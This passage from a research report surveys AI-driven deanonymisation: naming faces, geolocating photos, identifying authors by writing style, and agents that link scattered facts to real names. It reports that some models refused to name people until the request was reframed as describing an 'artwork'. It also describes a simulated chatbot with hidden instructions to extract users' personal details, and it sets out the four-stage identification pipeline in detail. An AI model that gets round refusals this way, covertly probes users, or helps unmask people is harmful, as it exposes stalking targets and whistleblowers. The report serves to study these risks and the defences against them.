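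The second way was to ask a vision-language model, which worked better and needed only one photograph. Webster and Furon tested four models on 4,000 of the people, asking for about ten names per person. The output included the right name for 52.5% of people with GPT-4o, 33.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 22.8% with Qwen2 and 8.4% with Pixtral. All except Qwen2 refused direct requests to name people, but answered when asked to describe the subject of an "artwork".

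GPT-4o's 52.5% is therefore the chance that one of about ten guesses is right, and the model gives no reliable sign of which one. To choose among the guesses, Webster and Furon mixed them with 10,000 other names and had CLIP pick the best fit. The extra names made the answers more precise, because an invented name now had to fit better than 10,000 others instead of nine. After this step, they could name 22.3% of people at 95% precision with GPT-4o, and 19.3% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

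GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so these figures may not hold for current models. Later models may have learned more faces from more captioned pictures, and their developers may also have changed what the training data contains.

### Public figures and private people

The larger problem with this evidence is that everyone in VGGFace2 is well known enough to have hundreds of photographs in a research collection. Seven in eight had their names in the training captions more than ten times. A student, a nurse or the woman in the bar may have no captioned photograph in the training data. The experiment can't show how often a model would name people like them, because the researchers counted every answer about the least-captioned people as an error.

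Recall for private people is probably very low, and precision would fall too, because the base rate is low. But many people are neither celebrities nor fully private. A local councillor, a campaigner, a reporter on a regional paper or a performer in pornography may have dozens of captioned pictures online, and some of these people have good reason to fear being found. Measuring recall against the number of captions, from zero to several hundred, would show where the risk begins. Webster and Furon's cut-off at ten captions is too coarse to show this.

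A face search engine compares a photograph with a gallery, so one picture published beside a name, on a staff page or in a wedding album, can be enough to identify someone. This is why NIST can report miss rates below 0.1% for ordinary people in official databases. The most exposed version of CLIP, given hundreds of photographs of each person, failed to name two-thirds of a group of public figures with comparable confidence. For private people, an AI system with access to a face search engine is therefore far more dangerous than one that relies on what it learned in training.

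### Linking details across pictures

A model that doesn't recognise a face may still be able to link it to details in other pictures. For example, a selfie shows a woman beside a blue car, a second picture shows the car's number plate, and a parcel label in a third shows an address. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 vision-language models on making such links in *MultiPriv*.

Sun and colleagues could not ethically do this with real people, so they invented 40. Each had ten images and a written description, with details such as a name, a face, a fingerprint, an address and travel records. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, match known details to the right individual, and follow chains of links, such as from a face to a place to an identity. The researchers counted wrong answers and refusals as failures, so a high score means a model was both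 able and willing to make the links.

The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.87 out of 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.83, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o scored 0.56. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 had one of the lower scores, 0.46, mainly because it refused 45% of the questions. It got 91% of the rest right, though that figure may overstate its ability somewhat, as the questions it answered could have been easier than those it refused.

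A version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters did as well as the one with 32 billion. A model that small runs on an ordinary computer, where no company can see the requests or refuse them. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised one Qwen3-VL score from 0.86 to as much as 0.93.

These scores measure only the last part of an investigation. Sun and colleagues gave the models the relevant pictures and made sure the links between them existed. A stalker first has to find the pictures among thousands unrelated to his target, and the number plate may not be visible in any of them. Someone who already has a folder of a person's posts is in a situation much closer to the test.

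### Locating a photograph

The place where a picture was taken can help identify the person who took it. In the earlier example of a woman in a postcode of 10,000 people, the postcode provided nearly 20 of the 33 bits needed to single her out. A stalker who already knows his target's name may need only a location.

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* describes these dangers, which include stalking, covert surveillance and discriminatory policing. It comes from PRIV-LOC, a project with three universities, funded by the UK AI Security Institute. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the project's tests of 25 models on four sets of photographs. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media.

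The difference makes sense because a random stretch of road may contain only tarmac and trees, whereas people tend to photograph things worth looking at, which are often distinctive. Tests on street views can therefore understate the risk to people who share their own pictures. However, a recognisable landmark gives little indication of where someone lives, so not all of the 61% poses a threat.

Models are also gaining tools for this work. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an agent that adapts its strategy to the difficulty of the picture and can run a reverse image search, which looks for similar images online. Such a search might also find another copy of the photograph next to its owner's name.

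In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) object to blanket limits on revealing where a photograph was taken, because naming a famous building is usually harmless, while giving the exact site of a protest could expose the people in the picture. They collected 1,200 real photographs and had annotators decide whether a model should give the exact place, only the city or country, or nothing. They then asked 14 models where each picture was taken.

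The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the same level of detail as the annotators for 49.7% of the pictures, compared with 33% for random choice. GPT-5 gave more detail than the annotators thought appropriate 47.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues selected pictures with sensitive content, such as bystanders, children and political events, so the rate of excess detail is probably lower for ordinary holiday photographs. They measured the precision of the answers but not their accuracy, so a wrong address counts as too much detail just as a correct one does.

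Yang and colleagues described the annotators' rules to the models and asked them to choose the proper level of detail from a list. Seven of the 14 models, all from OpenAI or Google, agreed with the annotators more often on this task than when simply asked where a picture was taken. GPT-5 agreed on 64.7% of the pictures with the list and 45.3% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 66.6% and 47.5%. These seven therefore seem to fail partly because they don't apply a distinction they can already make, which better training or instructions might correct for users who ask in good faith. The other seven, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open-weight models, agreed with the annotators less often when choosing from the list, so the same remedy may not work for them.

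## Experiments on writing style

People who never post a photograph of themselves still post text, and everyone has writing habits they seldom notice. Stylometry measures those habits through function words (such as *the*, *but* and *which*), punctuation, sentence structure and repeated errors, because these depend less on the topic than nouns and verbs do.

Suppose the same person reviews a plumber on one site and a film on another:

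> Rang him twice, no answer, which, fair enough, it was Sunday. But he came Monday, and he fixed the boiler, and he didnt charge for the first visit.

> Saw it on my own, which, fair enough, nobody I know likes horror. But I stayed to the end, and I enjoyed it, and I didnt sleep.

The two texts are about unrelated subjects, but both drop the opening *I*, use "which, fair enough", start the second sentence with *But*, chain clauses with *and*, and leave the apostrophe out of *didn't*. Very few people have all five of these habits, although many have one.

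A program compares such habits as numbers. One standard measure, Burrows' Delta, converts each count into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average writer. It then averages the differences between two writers' z-scores. Here is an invented case with three features:

| Feature | Average writer (standard deviation) | Anonymous text | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
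| *and* per 1,000 words | 28 (5) | 40 | 38 | 25 |
| *which* per 1,000 words | 4 (2) | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Words per sentence | 18 (4) | 12 | 13 | 20 |

For *and*, the anonymous text is 2.4 standard deviations above average and Writer A is 2.0 above, a difference of 0.4. The average difference over the three rows is 0.38 for Writer A and 2.5 for Writer B, so the program picks Writer A. Real programs use many more features. They also need fairly long texts, because a single *which* in a 30-word comment gives a rate of 33 per thousand words.

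Newer systems replace the hand-picked counts with a learned style embedding, the counterpart for texts of a face embedding.

Researchers use these methods to pick a text's author from a list of candidates (attribution) and to decide whether the same person wrote two texts (verification). Without a list of candidates, a stylometry program can't name the author because it has nothing to compare the text with, but a language model sometimes can if its training data contained enough writing under the author's name.

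In 1964, Mosteller and Wallace used word counts to work out whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve disputed Federalist papers. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) treats their study as the origin of quantitative stylometry. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested a program that tried to pick the right author from 100,000 bloggers. Its first guess was right about 20% of the time. Leaving doubtful cases unanswered raised precision above 80% but lost about half of the correct answers. The PAN shared tasks, a series of competitions in text forensics, have since provided common test sets, including some for verifying authorship across different topics and genres.

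### Choosing from a list of candidates

A language model needs some information about the candidate authors to identify who wrote a text. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three open models that received only labels for the authors and no samples of their writing. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three authors and 8.0% with fifteen, little better than guessing.

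AI can identify an author much more accurately when it has samples of the candidates' writing. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare news articles using twelve features, such as word length, punctuation and vocabulary. With 500 earlier articles per journalist, the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.83 when it looked for one journalist's work and 0.36 when it had to tell ten journalists apart. When it had to find the candidates itself, it ranked the true author first for only 7.8% of articles, even with a database prepared in advance. These results may partly reflect subject matter rather than style, because Zhang and Zhang did not hold topic constant and the agent used keywords to find candidates.

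In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) tested a learned style embedding on 250 Reddit users. Given eight posts from an account, the embedding always placed the right user among its top eight matches. The posts were all about poverty and financial hardship, which kept the broad topic constant, but some of the matching may rest on personal details that recur across a user's posts, such as an illness or a lost job.

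Tests that compare texts from different genres make it harder to match them by subject. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) reports that a system built on language models ranked the true author in the top eight more often than the previous best system on two such benchmarks, by 22 percentage points on one and 34 on the other. Even a small model can learn an author's style from book-length texts. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of eight authors, and each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the other seven.

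### Naming an author with no list

In spring 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it. The model named her. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that it also recognised her from a school progress report and from about 500 words of a fantasy novel. The columnist Megan McArdle got the same result with 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). Stevens, who calls himself a very minor internet personality, repeated the experiment successfully in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). People are more likely to write about such a test when it works, so these stories can't show how often it does.

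Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, measured this on a large scale. They gave each model a single text, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples, and asked for the author's name. One co-author had been a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2020 and could test the models on 15,136 reviews that had never been public. The other texts were private reviews contributed by six people, or new public writing. These are the shares of texts for which the models gave the right name:

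| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Private reviews by six people | 398 | 56.0% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Research papers (any co-author) | 120 | 46.2% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31.1% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

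The Reddit comments had at least 200 words, and the stories ran from 181 words to almost 21,000. Fable 5.2 named the writer for 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

On a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when it could choose from the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. The highest possible score with the list was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off it.

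Someone with many anonymous texts could also use the model's stated confidence to narrow its answers to a short list of mostly correct names. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

### Matching the subject instead of the style

A system that seems to recognise style may be recognising the subject. If only one candidate writes about beekeeping, a text about bees is easy to attribute, and the system's success reveals nothing about how that candidate writes. (Some methods match people by what they say on purpose, as Lermen and colleagues did.)

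Topic can account for much of a style classifier's apparent ability to recognize authors. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a style classifier matched 53.2% of research abstracts to their authors. It still matched 31.0%, far above chance, on versions that kept the topic but not the author's style.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether models could pick a paper's author from five candidates, given only its title and abstract. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is below chance, so they are a poor baseline. Gloire and Mitra also had the model make a shortlist covering half of its total confidence. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlist averaged 1.8 names and included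 the true author 84% of the time. When the wrong candidates were closely matched experts on the same topic, it averaged 2.8 names and included the true author 51.5% of the time. A random shortlist of that length would include the author about 56% of the time, so the model had no visible advantage with the hardest candidates. It did better than chance against another set of experts, but those candidates were probably less closely matched.

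One way to make style embeddings rely less on topic is to control for it during training. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a method by Wegmann and colleagues that treats text from the same conversation as being on the same topic, so that an embedding can learn to distinguish people who are discussing the same thing. The resulting embeddings depended less on content than earlier ones did.

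Desai and colleagues ran their own test on 34 new papers. When asked who works on a paper's topic, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers given five keywords, and for 53% given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author for 76%. Much of its apparent skill with papers therefore comes from information about who studies what. Topic was much less useful for identifying journal reviewers. The model named 2% of them from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28% from the review itself.

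Style doesn't explain all of that gap either, because a review also contains its writer's opinions, expertise and favourite references. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of the others. Its explanations may not show which clues it used. Piper found the models' reasons for naming her often absurd, and thought the models had made them up afterwards.

### Writers whom the model already knows

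The texts in these tests were private or new, so the models can hardly have memorised them. But the models may have learned a lot about the writers, a separate confound that makes the results for prolific authors a very poor guide to the risk for everyone else.

In Desai and colleagues' Reddit test, Fable 5.2 identified 2% of comments from accounts with no activity in the same forum over twelve months, 13% from accounts with up to 50 posts, and 69% from those with more than 500. It named the writer for all 34 stories by people with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but for only 4% of stories by people with no profile there. The ICML reviewers are also relatively easy to identify, since most reviewers for such a conference have published papers under their own names. The model identified none of the reviewers whose names it did not recognise.

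Reddit shows the username beside each comment, so recovering it harms nobody. Harm could come from the model recognising the same person on a second account or another site, where they may write differently, but the Reddit experiment didn't test this.

Piper tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, and Claude failed to identify them. Mills makes a related point in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* about Piper herself, who is well known in a particular niche and typical of its style. For several passages, though, Claude named other people in the same circle of friends. Someone who acted on such an answer would have the wrong person, but that person might be able to introduce them to the author.

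AI models can recognise a growing number of writers. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months later, identified who wrote 31%. More reasoning also helps models identify less familiar writers. For 19 accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest.

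A person with little public writing is probably still safe from a stranger who pastes one of her posts into a chatbot. She is less safe from a former partner who has years of her emails, because he can supply the writing samples himself and may have only one suspect to check.

### Hiding style by rewriting

The obvious defence is to have a model rewrite a text before posting it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to disguise the style and keep the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 to name the author again:

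| Texts | Original | Rewritten (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

These results also help separate the effect of wording from that of topic. If the rewriting preserved the content, most of the correct answers on private reviews depended on wording, but few of those on papers did. Rewriting gave famous writers little protection. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, it named the right author for 32 before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

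Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a small model describe a person's style from five samples and then rewrite the person's texts without those traits. On a scale of 0 to 100, a classifier's F1 fell from 66 to 26 for ten bloggers and from 77 to 21 for nine writers of Google reviews. An attacker who retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews raised the F1 to 35.

The rewritten texts lost some of their meaning, scoring about 0.70 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. In one example, an article on "human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". A second model kept the bloggers' meaning better, at 0.82, but left the classifier's score at 49. Adding heavy random noise to the word choice lowered that score to 7 but made the text nearly unreadable. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a low F1 can mean lost content as well as hidden style, so the method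 may hide style less well than the scores suggest.

Rewriting a text protects its author better against a broad search than against an attacker who already has a suspect. In Zhang and Zhang's broad search, a plain paraphrase cut the share of articles with the true author in the top three from 15.6% to 3.5%. Against an attacker looking for one journalist, it lowered F1 only from 0.83 to 0.76. Rewriting guided by the features that had exposed the author lowered F1 to 0.56, close to guessing.

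Rewriting posts to hide their author's style also protects less as posts accumulate, because small traces of style add up. Ma and colleagues tested two existing methods that rewrite each post separately. With 16 posts from each blogger, the true author still ranked among the top eight candidates 84% of the time with one method and 94% with the other. Their own method, which chooses the rewrites together so that one group of a person's posts doesn't resemble another, reduced this to 61%.

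Letting a model write the whole text appears to hide the author better. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of the journal reviews that a detector labelled as AI-generated, compared with 45% of those labelled as human-written. Having a model write the text is of little use to a whistleblower or an abuse survivor who wants to tell the story in their own words.

### Why a developer can't easily withhold it

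The ability to compare styles has many ordinary uses. An editor needs it to notice that one paragraph doesn't sound like the rest, and a chatbot needs it to correct a letter without changing the writer's voice. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) lists plagiarism detection among the uses of stylometry, and a sudden change of style in an essay is a common reason to suspect copying. Khan and colleagues' defence also depends on this ability, because it starts by having a model describe the style it should hide.

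A safeguard could more narrowly target the link between a particular name and a style, but models also use that link for imitation. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. It attributed at least one imitation to the right account for 45% of the accounts that it knew and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither knew nor recognised. The model therefore seems to use the same knowledge for both recognition and imitation.

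Few people need a model to imitate an obscure Reddit user, so a developer would lose little of value by removing the model's knowledge of how private people write, if it could remove only that knowledge. The model could still compare two texts, which would be enough for a stalker who has a target's old emails to recognize the target's anonymous posts.

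## Experiments on scattered facts

People who disguise their writing style still reveal facts about themselves through what they write about, such as a commute in one post and a sister's wedding in another. Piecing such facts together to identify someone used to take a patient human investigator. By 2023, language models could infer a person's traits from their posts. Most of the evidence that they can also find the person's name dates from 2026.

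### Inferring traits from posts

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer eight traits of each user, including location, age, occupation and income. In one illustrative example, a user complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

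GPT-4 did best: its first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%). The researchers had needed about 112 hours to label the same users by hand, although they could see which forum each comment came from and look things up online, and GPT-4 could do neither. They estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as a human and took less than a hundredth of the time.

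The users never confirmed the answers. GPT-4 was counted as right when it agreed with a careful human reader who was fairly sure of the answer, and the test leaves out any trait that no reader could work out.

Deleting the obvious clues only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal traits. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial software that removes details such as places, ages and organisations, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The software worked best on comments that stated the trait outright. On the comments that human readers had found hardest, accuracy across the affected traits fell only from 69% to 62%, because the clues were slang or local knowledge that the software didn't recognise.

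Traits like these rarely identify anyone by themselves. Suppose a user's comments point to a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne. The city has about five million people, so roughly 30,000 women fit, and singling her out takes about 15 more bits of information. An unusual job and an odd hobby would probably be enough, but the searcher would still have to find a page that connects them with a name.

### The four stages of a match

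Lermen and colleagues automated the rest with a four-stage method. Like the Netflix method, it scores everyone in a gallery and returns a match only when one candidate stands out, but it starts from ordinary prose instead of a table of ratings.

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarises whatever might help to identify them, such as a city, a profession or a remark about a former school.
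2. **Search.** The system turns each summary into an embedding and retrieves the people in the gallery whose embeddings lie closest. This cuts tens of thousands of candidates down to a shortlist.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the shortlist with the summary in detail and picks the best match, or none. In some of the tests, a stronger model then checks the pick.
4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker acts only on matches above a chosen threshold.

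The first test was to find 987 people's accounts among 89,000 on the forum Hacker News, starting from their LinkedIn profiles. These 987 people are the users mentioned earlier who had linked the two accounts themselves. A stalker or a vindictive employer would also start with a person they know and try to find what she says under a pseudonym.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
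|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All stages, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All stages, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 0.1% is a poor baseline because the Netflix method worked well on long lists of rated films, while the adapted version compares 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, that many software engineers share. The second row is a better baseline because it isolates the effect of the later stages. Embeddings produce a good shortlist but don't reliably distinguish a near-certain match from a merely similar person, and most of the gain at 99% precision comes from having a model examine the candidates.

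The 45.1% figure is not very reliable. It corresponds to 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones alongside them, so one or two confident mistakes can change the result substantially. In the same paper's analysis of gallery size, recall at 99% precision among the 89,000 accounts is 33.0%, presumably from a separate run, whereas the two recall figures at 90% precision differ by only one point.

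### How much a person has to give away

A second test used much thinner information. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different accounts. The system saw only which films each "account" had discussed, with the opinions and dates. Its success depended heavily on how many films appeared on both sides:

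| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Across all users, recall at 90% precision was 8.5%. This figure overstates the method's performance, because the researchers excluded everyone whose two sets of posts had no film in common. Someone who discusses only films on a second account is therefore fairly safe from this method.

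Those rates are far below the 68% that Narayanan and Shmatikov reached with two Netflix ratings and accurate dates. A Netflix record contains an exact score and day, whereas a model reading Reddit has to estimate the score from the tone of a comment.

Ko and colleagues sampled 1,000 subscribers from the Netflix data and took two ratings from each, adding errors of up to one star to the ratings and up to three weeks to their dates. An agent running GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the original method, though I would not read much into the size of that gap.

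The 56.0% comes from a version that tolerates date errors of up to two weeks, although the test added errors of up to three weeks. With a three-week tolerance, the original method reached 60.2%. It also gives no answer when two subscribers have nearly equal scores. That rule is sensible, but it probably lowered the method's success rate in this test, because every target was in the gallery. With eight ratings, both methods reached about 99%. Claude 4.5 reached only 53.3% with two ratings.

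For their third test, Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, discarded a year in the middle, and tried to match each earlier half to the right later half among 10,000. This simulates a person who abandons one account and later opens another. The full method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. All the users in the test had written at least 200 comments over three years or more, and none was trying to hide the link between the two halves, as someone with a secret second account would.

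The confidence scores in this test came from a tournament, in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and judged which was more plausible. This method only works with a large batch of targets, so it would suit a government trying to identify every account on a forum but not a man looking for one woman.

Lermen and colleagues project that the same method would still match about 35% of users among a million candidates at 90% precision. They describe this as a coarse estimate, since it is another straight-line projection and extends a hundred times beyond the data. A real attacker would also have to collect and summarise a million people's posts first. Lermen and colleagues suggest that forums limit bulk downloads as a partial defence, which can make that collection harder.

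### Searching the open web

An attacker often has no gallery. For that case Lermen and colleagues tested their web-searching agent, at a few dollars per person, on three groups whose identities they knew:

| Group | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| 25 academics on Reddit whose usernames gave their real names | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
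| 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn page for career advice | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |

The summaries given to the agent were anonymous only in a narrow sense, because they still included employers, universities, local cafés and the names of colleagues. Many people who write under a pseudonym would reveal much less. The career-advice group resembles them more closely, because its posts were mostly about software engineering in general. The agent named only a quarter of that group.

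Other tests used text from people who had not published their identities with it. In December 2025, after removing some identifying details, Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. The 125 scientists interviewed each described a recent research project, and a project can be distinctive enough to identify a scientist once the paper about it is public.

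In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 scientists who seemed to be describing published work in redacted interview transcripts, and had an agent look for the publications. The agent found six, in about four minutes and for less than 50 cents each. Some were theses, which have a single author, and the others narrowed the interviewee down to a list of co-authors. When Li told Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

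Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. Ko and colleagues identified six. The matches were 25% of the interviews that Li selected and 27% of those that Lermen and colleagues selected, but 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists. The researchers can't be sure of any match, because only Anthropic and the interviewees know the true identities. They checked each match by comparing the transcript with the publication, which is good evidence when a dozen technical details agree.

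The same doubt applies to a test on old search histories. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. For ten of them, an agent with web access produced a name that the researchers could corroborate from public sources. In one case it combined a specialised profession, some local institutions and a taste for particular venues until only one person fitted. The researchers had picked the 40 as promising cases from a very large collection, so the one-in-four result does not estimate the share of AOL users an agent could name. To get cases where the right answer was known for certain, the team also built InferLink, a benchmark of invented records.

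### Tests with known answers

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested models on invented interviews with real people whose identities the researchers knew, so they could check the models' guesses. The 822 people had taken public questions on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to write an interview with each person about AI at work, and the researchers removed the names. They then had 15 combinations of models and settings try to identify each person.

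The five best combinations named 47–48% of the people, counting an interview as solved if any of the model's suggestions was right. Two of these combinations used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. An attacker could also tell which answers to trust, because keeping only the answers the model marked as high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest combinations with web search.

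Wen and Li also measured how much of this ability came from searching and how much from memory, which Lermen and colleagues could only guess at. With web search switched off, three open-weight models still named between 15% and 28% of the people. In about half of the successes with search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash typed the right name into a query before any result had shown it, so the search only confirmed a guess. Removing the search tool would therefore leave a good part of the ability in place, at least for people with this much public presence.

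For everyone else, the hard part is finding the right page. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time. But even the most successful searcher got results containing the name for only 53% of the interviews.

The main weakness of this test is that every identifying fact in an interview came from a web page about that person, so there was always something to find. Real interviews include many facts that nobody has put online. When Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviewees, they got 43 matches (3.4%). They used a smaller model and kept a match only if repeated runs mostly agreed, so a stronger attacker might find more. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a match is right, because an agent can repeat the same mistake. The true figure for ordinary professionals is probably much closer to 3.4% than to 48%.

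In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) studied people whose identities were confirmed and who had not been chosen for being easy to find. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who consented to the attempt, and simulated three weeks of phone location records, similar to those data brokers sell, around each person's real home and workplace. An agent worked out the two addresses and searched public sources for someone who matched both.

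The agent named 18 people correctly and one wrongly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each. The researchers also searched by hand and judged that only 25 of the 43 participants could be named, so the agent found 72% of those. In a comparable experiment from 2007, Krumm used an online telephone directory and named about 5% of 172 drivers. The Swiss sample is small, and conditions were favourable. Nearly half of the participants lived in a building with only one household, where a home address is much stronger evidence than in a block of flats, and the agent could look up the number of homes in each building in a national register.

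This matters for location data because a buyer no longer needs an analyst to identify a person from a track. Most stalkers can't get the antenna records discussed earlier, but brokers sell location records.

### Where identification failed

The best-known negative result involves Swiss court rulings, which omit the parties' names. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether language models could name the people in 7,673 rulings by the Federal Supreme Court, which helped check the answers. The models named only one person, but on Wikipedia biographies with the name blanked out, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right within five guesses 71% of the time.

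Those models had no web search, so the experiment shows that they could not identify the defendants from their training data, which is unsurprising for people who appeared briefly in a local newspaper. GPT-4 was also given only the 50 rulings on which other models had made plausible guesses, and it declined to guess. The same researchers then found seven rulings that they could link to news stories by hand, and gave GPT-4 a collection of articles that included those stories. It identified five of the seven defendants, but gave a full name for only one.

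The seven cases are too few to estimate how many defendants are at risk. They do suggest that the models had failed because they lacked the newspaper archive, which a modern agent may be able to search for itself. Repeating the test on the full set of rulings with such an agent would show whether the reassuring result still holds, and the court could again check the answers.

A newer, mostly unsuccessful attempt to identify people is harder to dismiss. Ko and colleagues took 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group, selected 30 conversations with private content, masked the explicit identifiers and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent identified one person, correctly. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the possibilities to a broad group. Much of what people tell chatbots, such as a sore knee or a quarrel with a landlord, doesn't appear on any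 public page.

A chatbot can draw out more identifying details by asking questions. Li noticed that in several of the interviews that could be traced to a publication, the interviewees gave the decisive details only in response to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. Staab and colleagues had earlier simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to learn where its users lived, their age and their sex. It inferred 59% of these attributes, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

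### Easy subjects and careful ones

Nearly all of these experiments share the Hacker News test's bias toward people who are easy to find. Lermen and colleagues argue that this bias inflates recall but does not affect how often the system guesses wrongly, and that any name it gives is therefore likely to be right in any setting.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premise is true. On Hacker News, their agent wrongly named 25 of 338 people, or 7.4%. Suppose it makes mistakes at the same rate on 1,000 people who have been careful, and names only 50 of them correctly. It would also name 74 people wrongly, and precision would fall from 90% to 40%. An attacker could raise the threshold to compensate, but would then find even fewer people.

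When Wen and Li's models were confident about a professor, they were right 90% of the time, compared with 48% for an actor. Recall differed even more, averaging 51% for professors and 6% for actors across the model combinations. A professor's employer, speciality and publications are all indexed online and together identify one person, whereas an actor shares a film credit with a large cast.

The people most at risk are therefore those whose pseudonymous posts repeat facts that a public page lists beside their name. Fame is a poor predictor of this risk. A scientist who discusses her experiments on a forum is easy to identify, but a nurse who writes about night shifts is much harder to identify unless she also mentions a half-marathon she won.

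The experiments may also understate the danger. The researchers used only public sources and did not deceive anyone. Thees and colleagues point out that an attacker could add face recognition and people-search services, or have the agent contact the target under a false identity. Models are improving as well. Wen and Li found that increasing the reasoning effort of one small model, GPT-5 Mini, raised its success rate on the same interviews from 25% to 39%.

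### Removing the facts before publication

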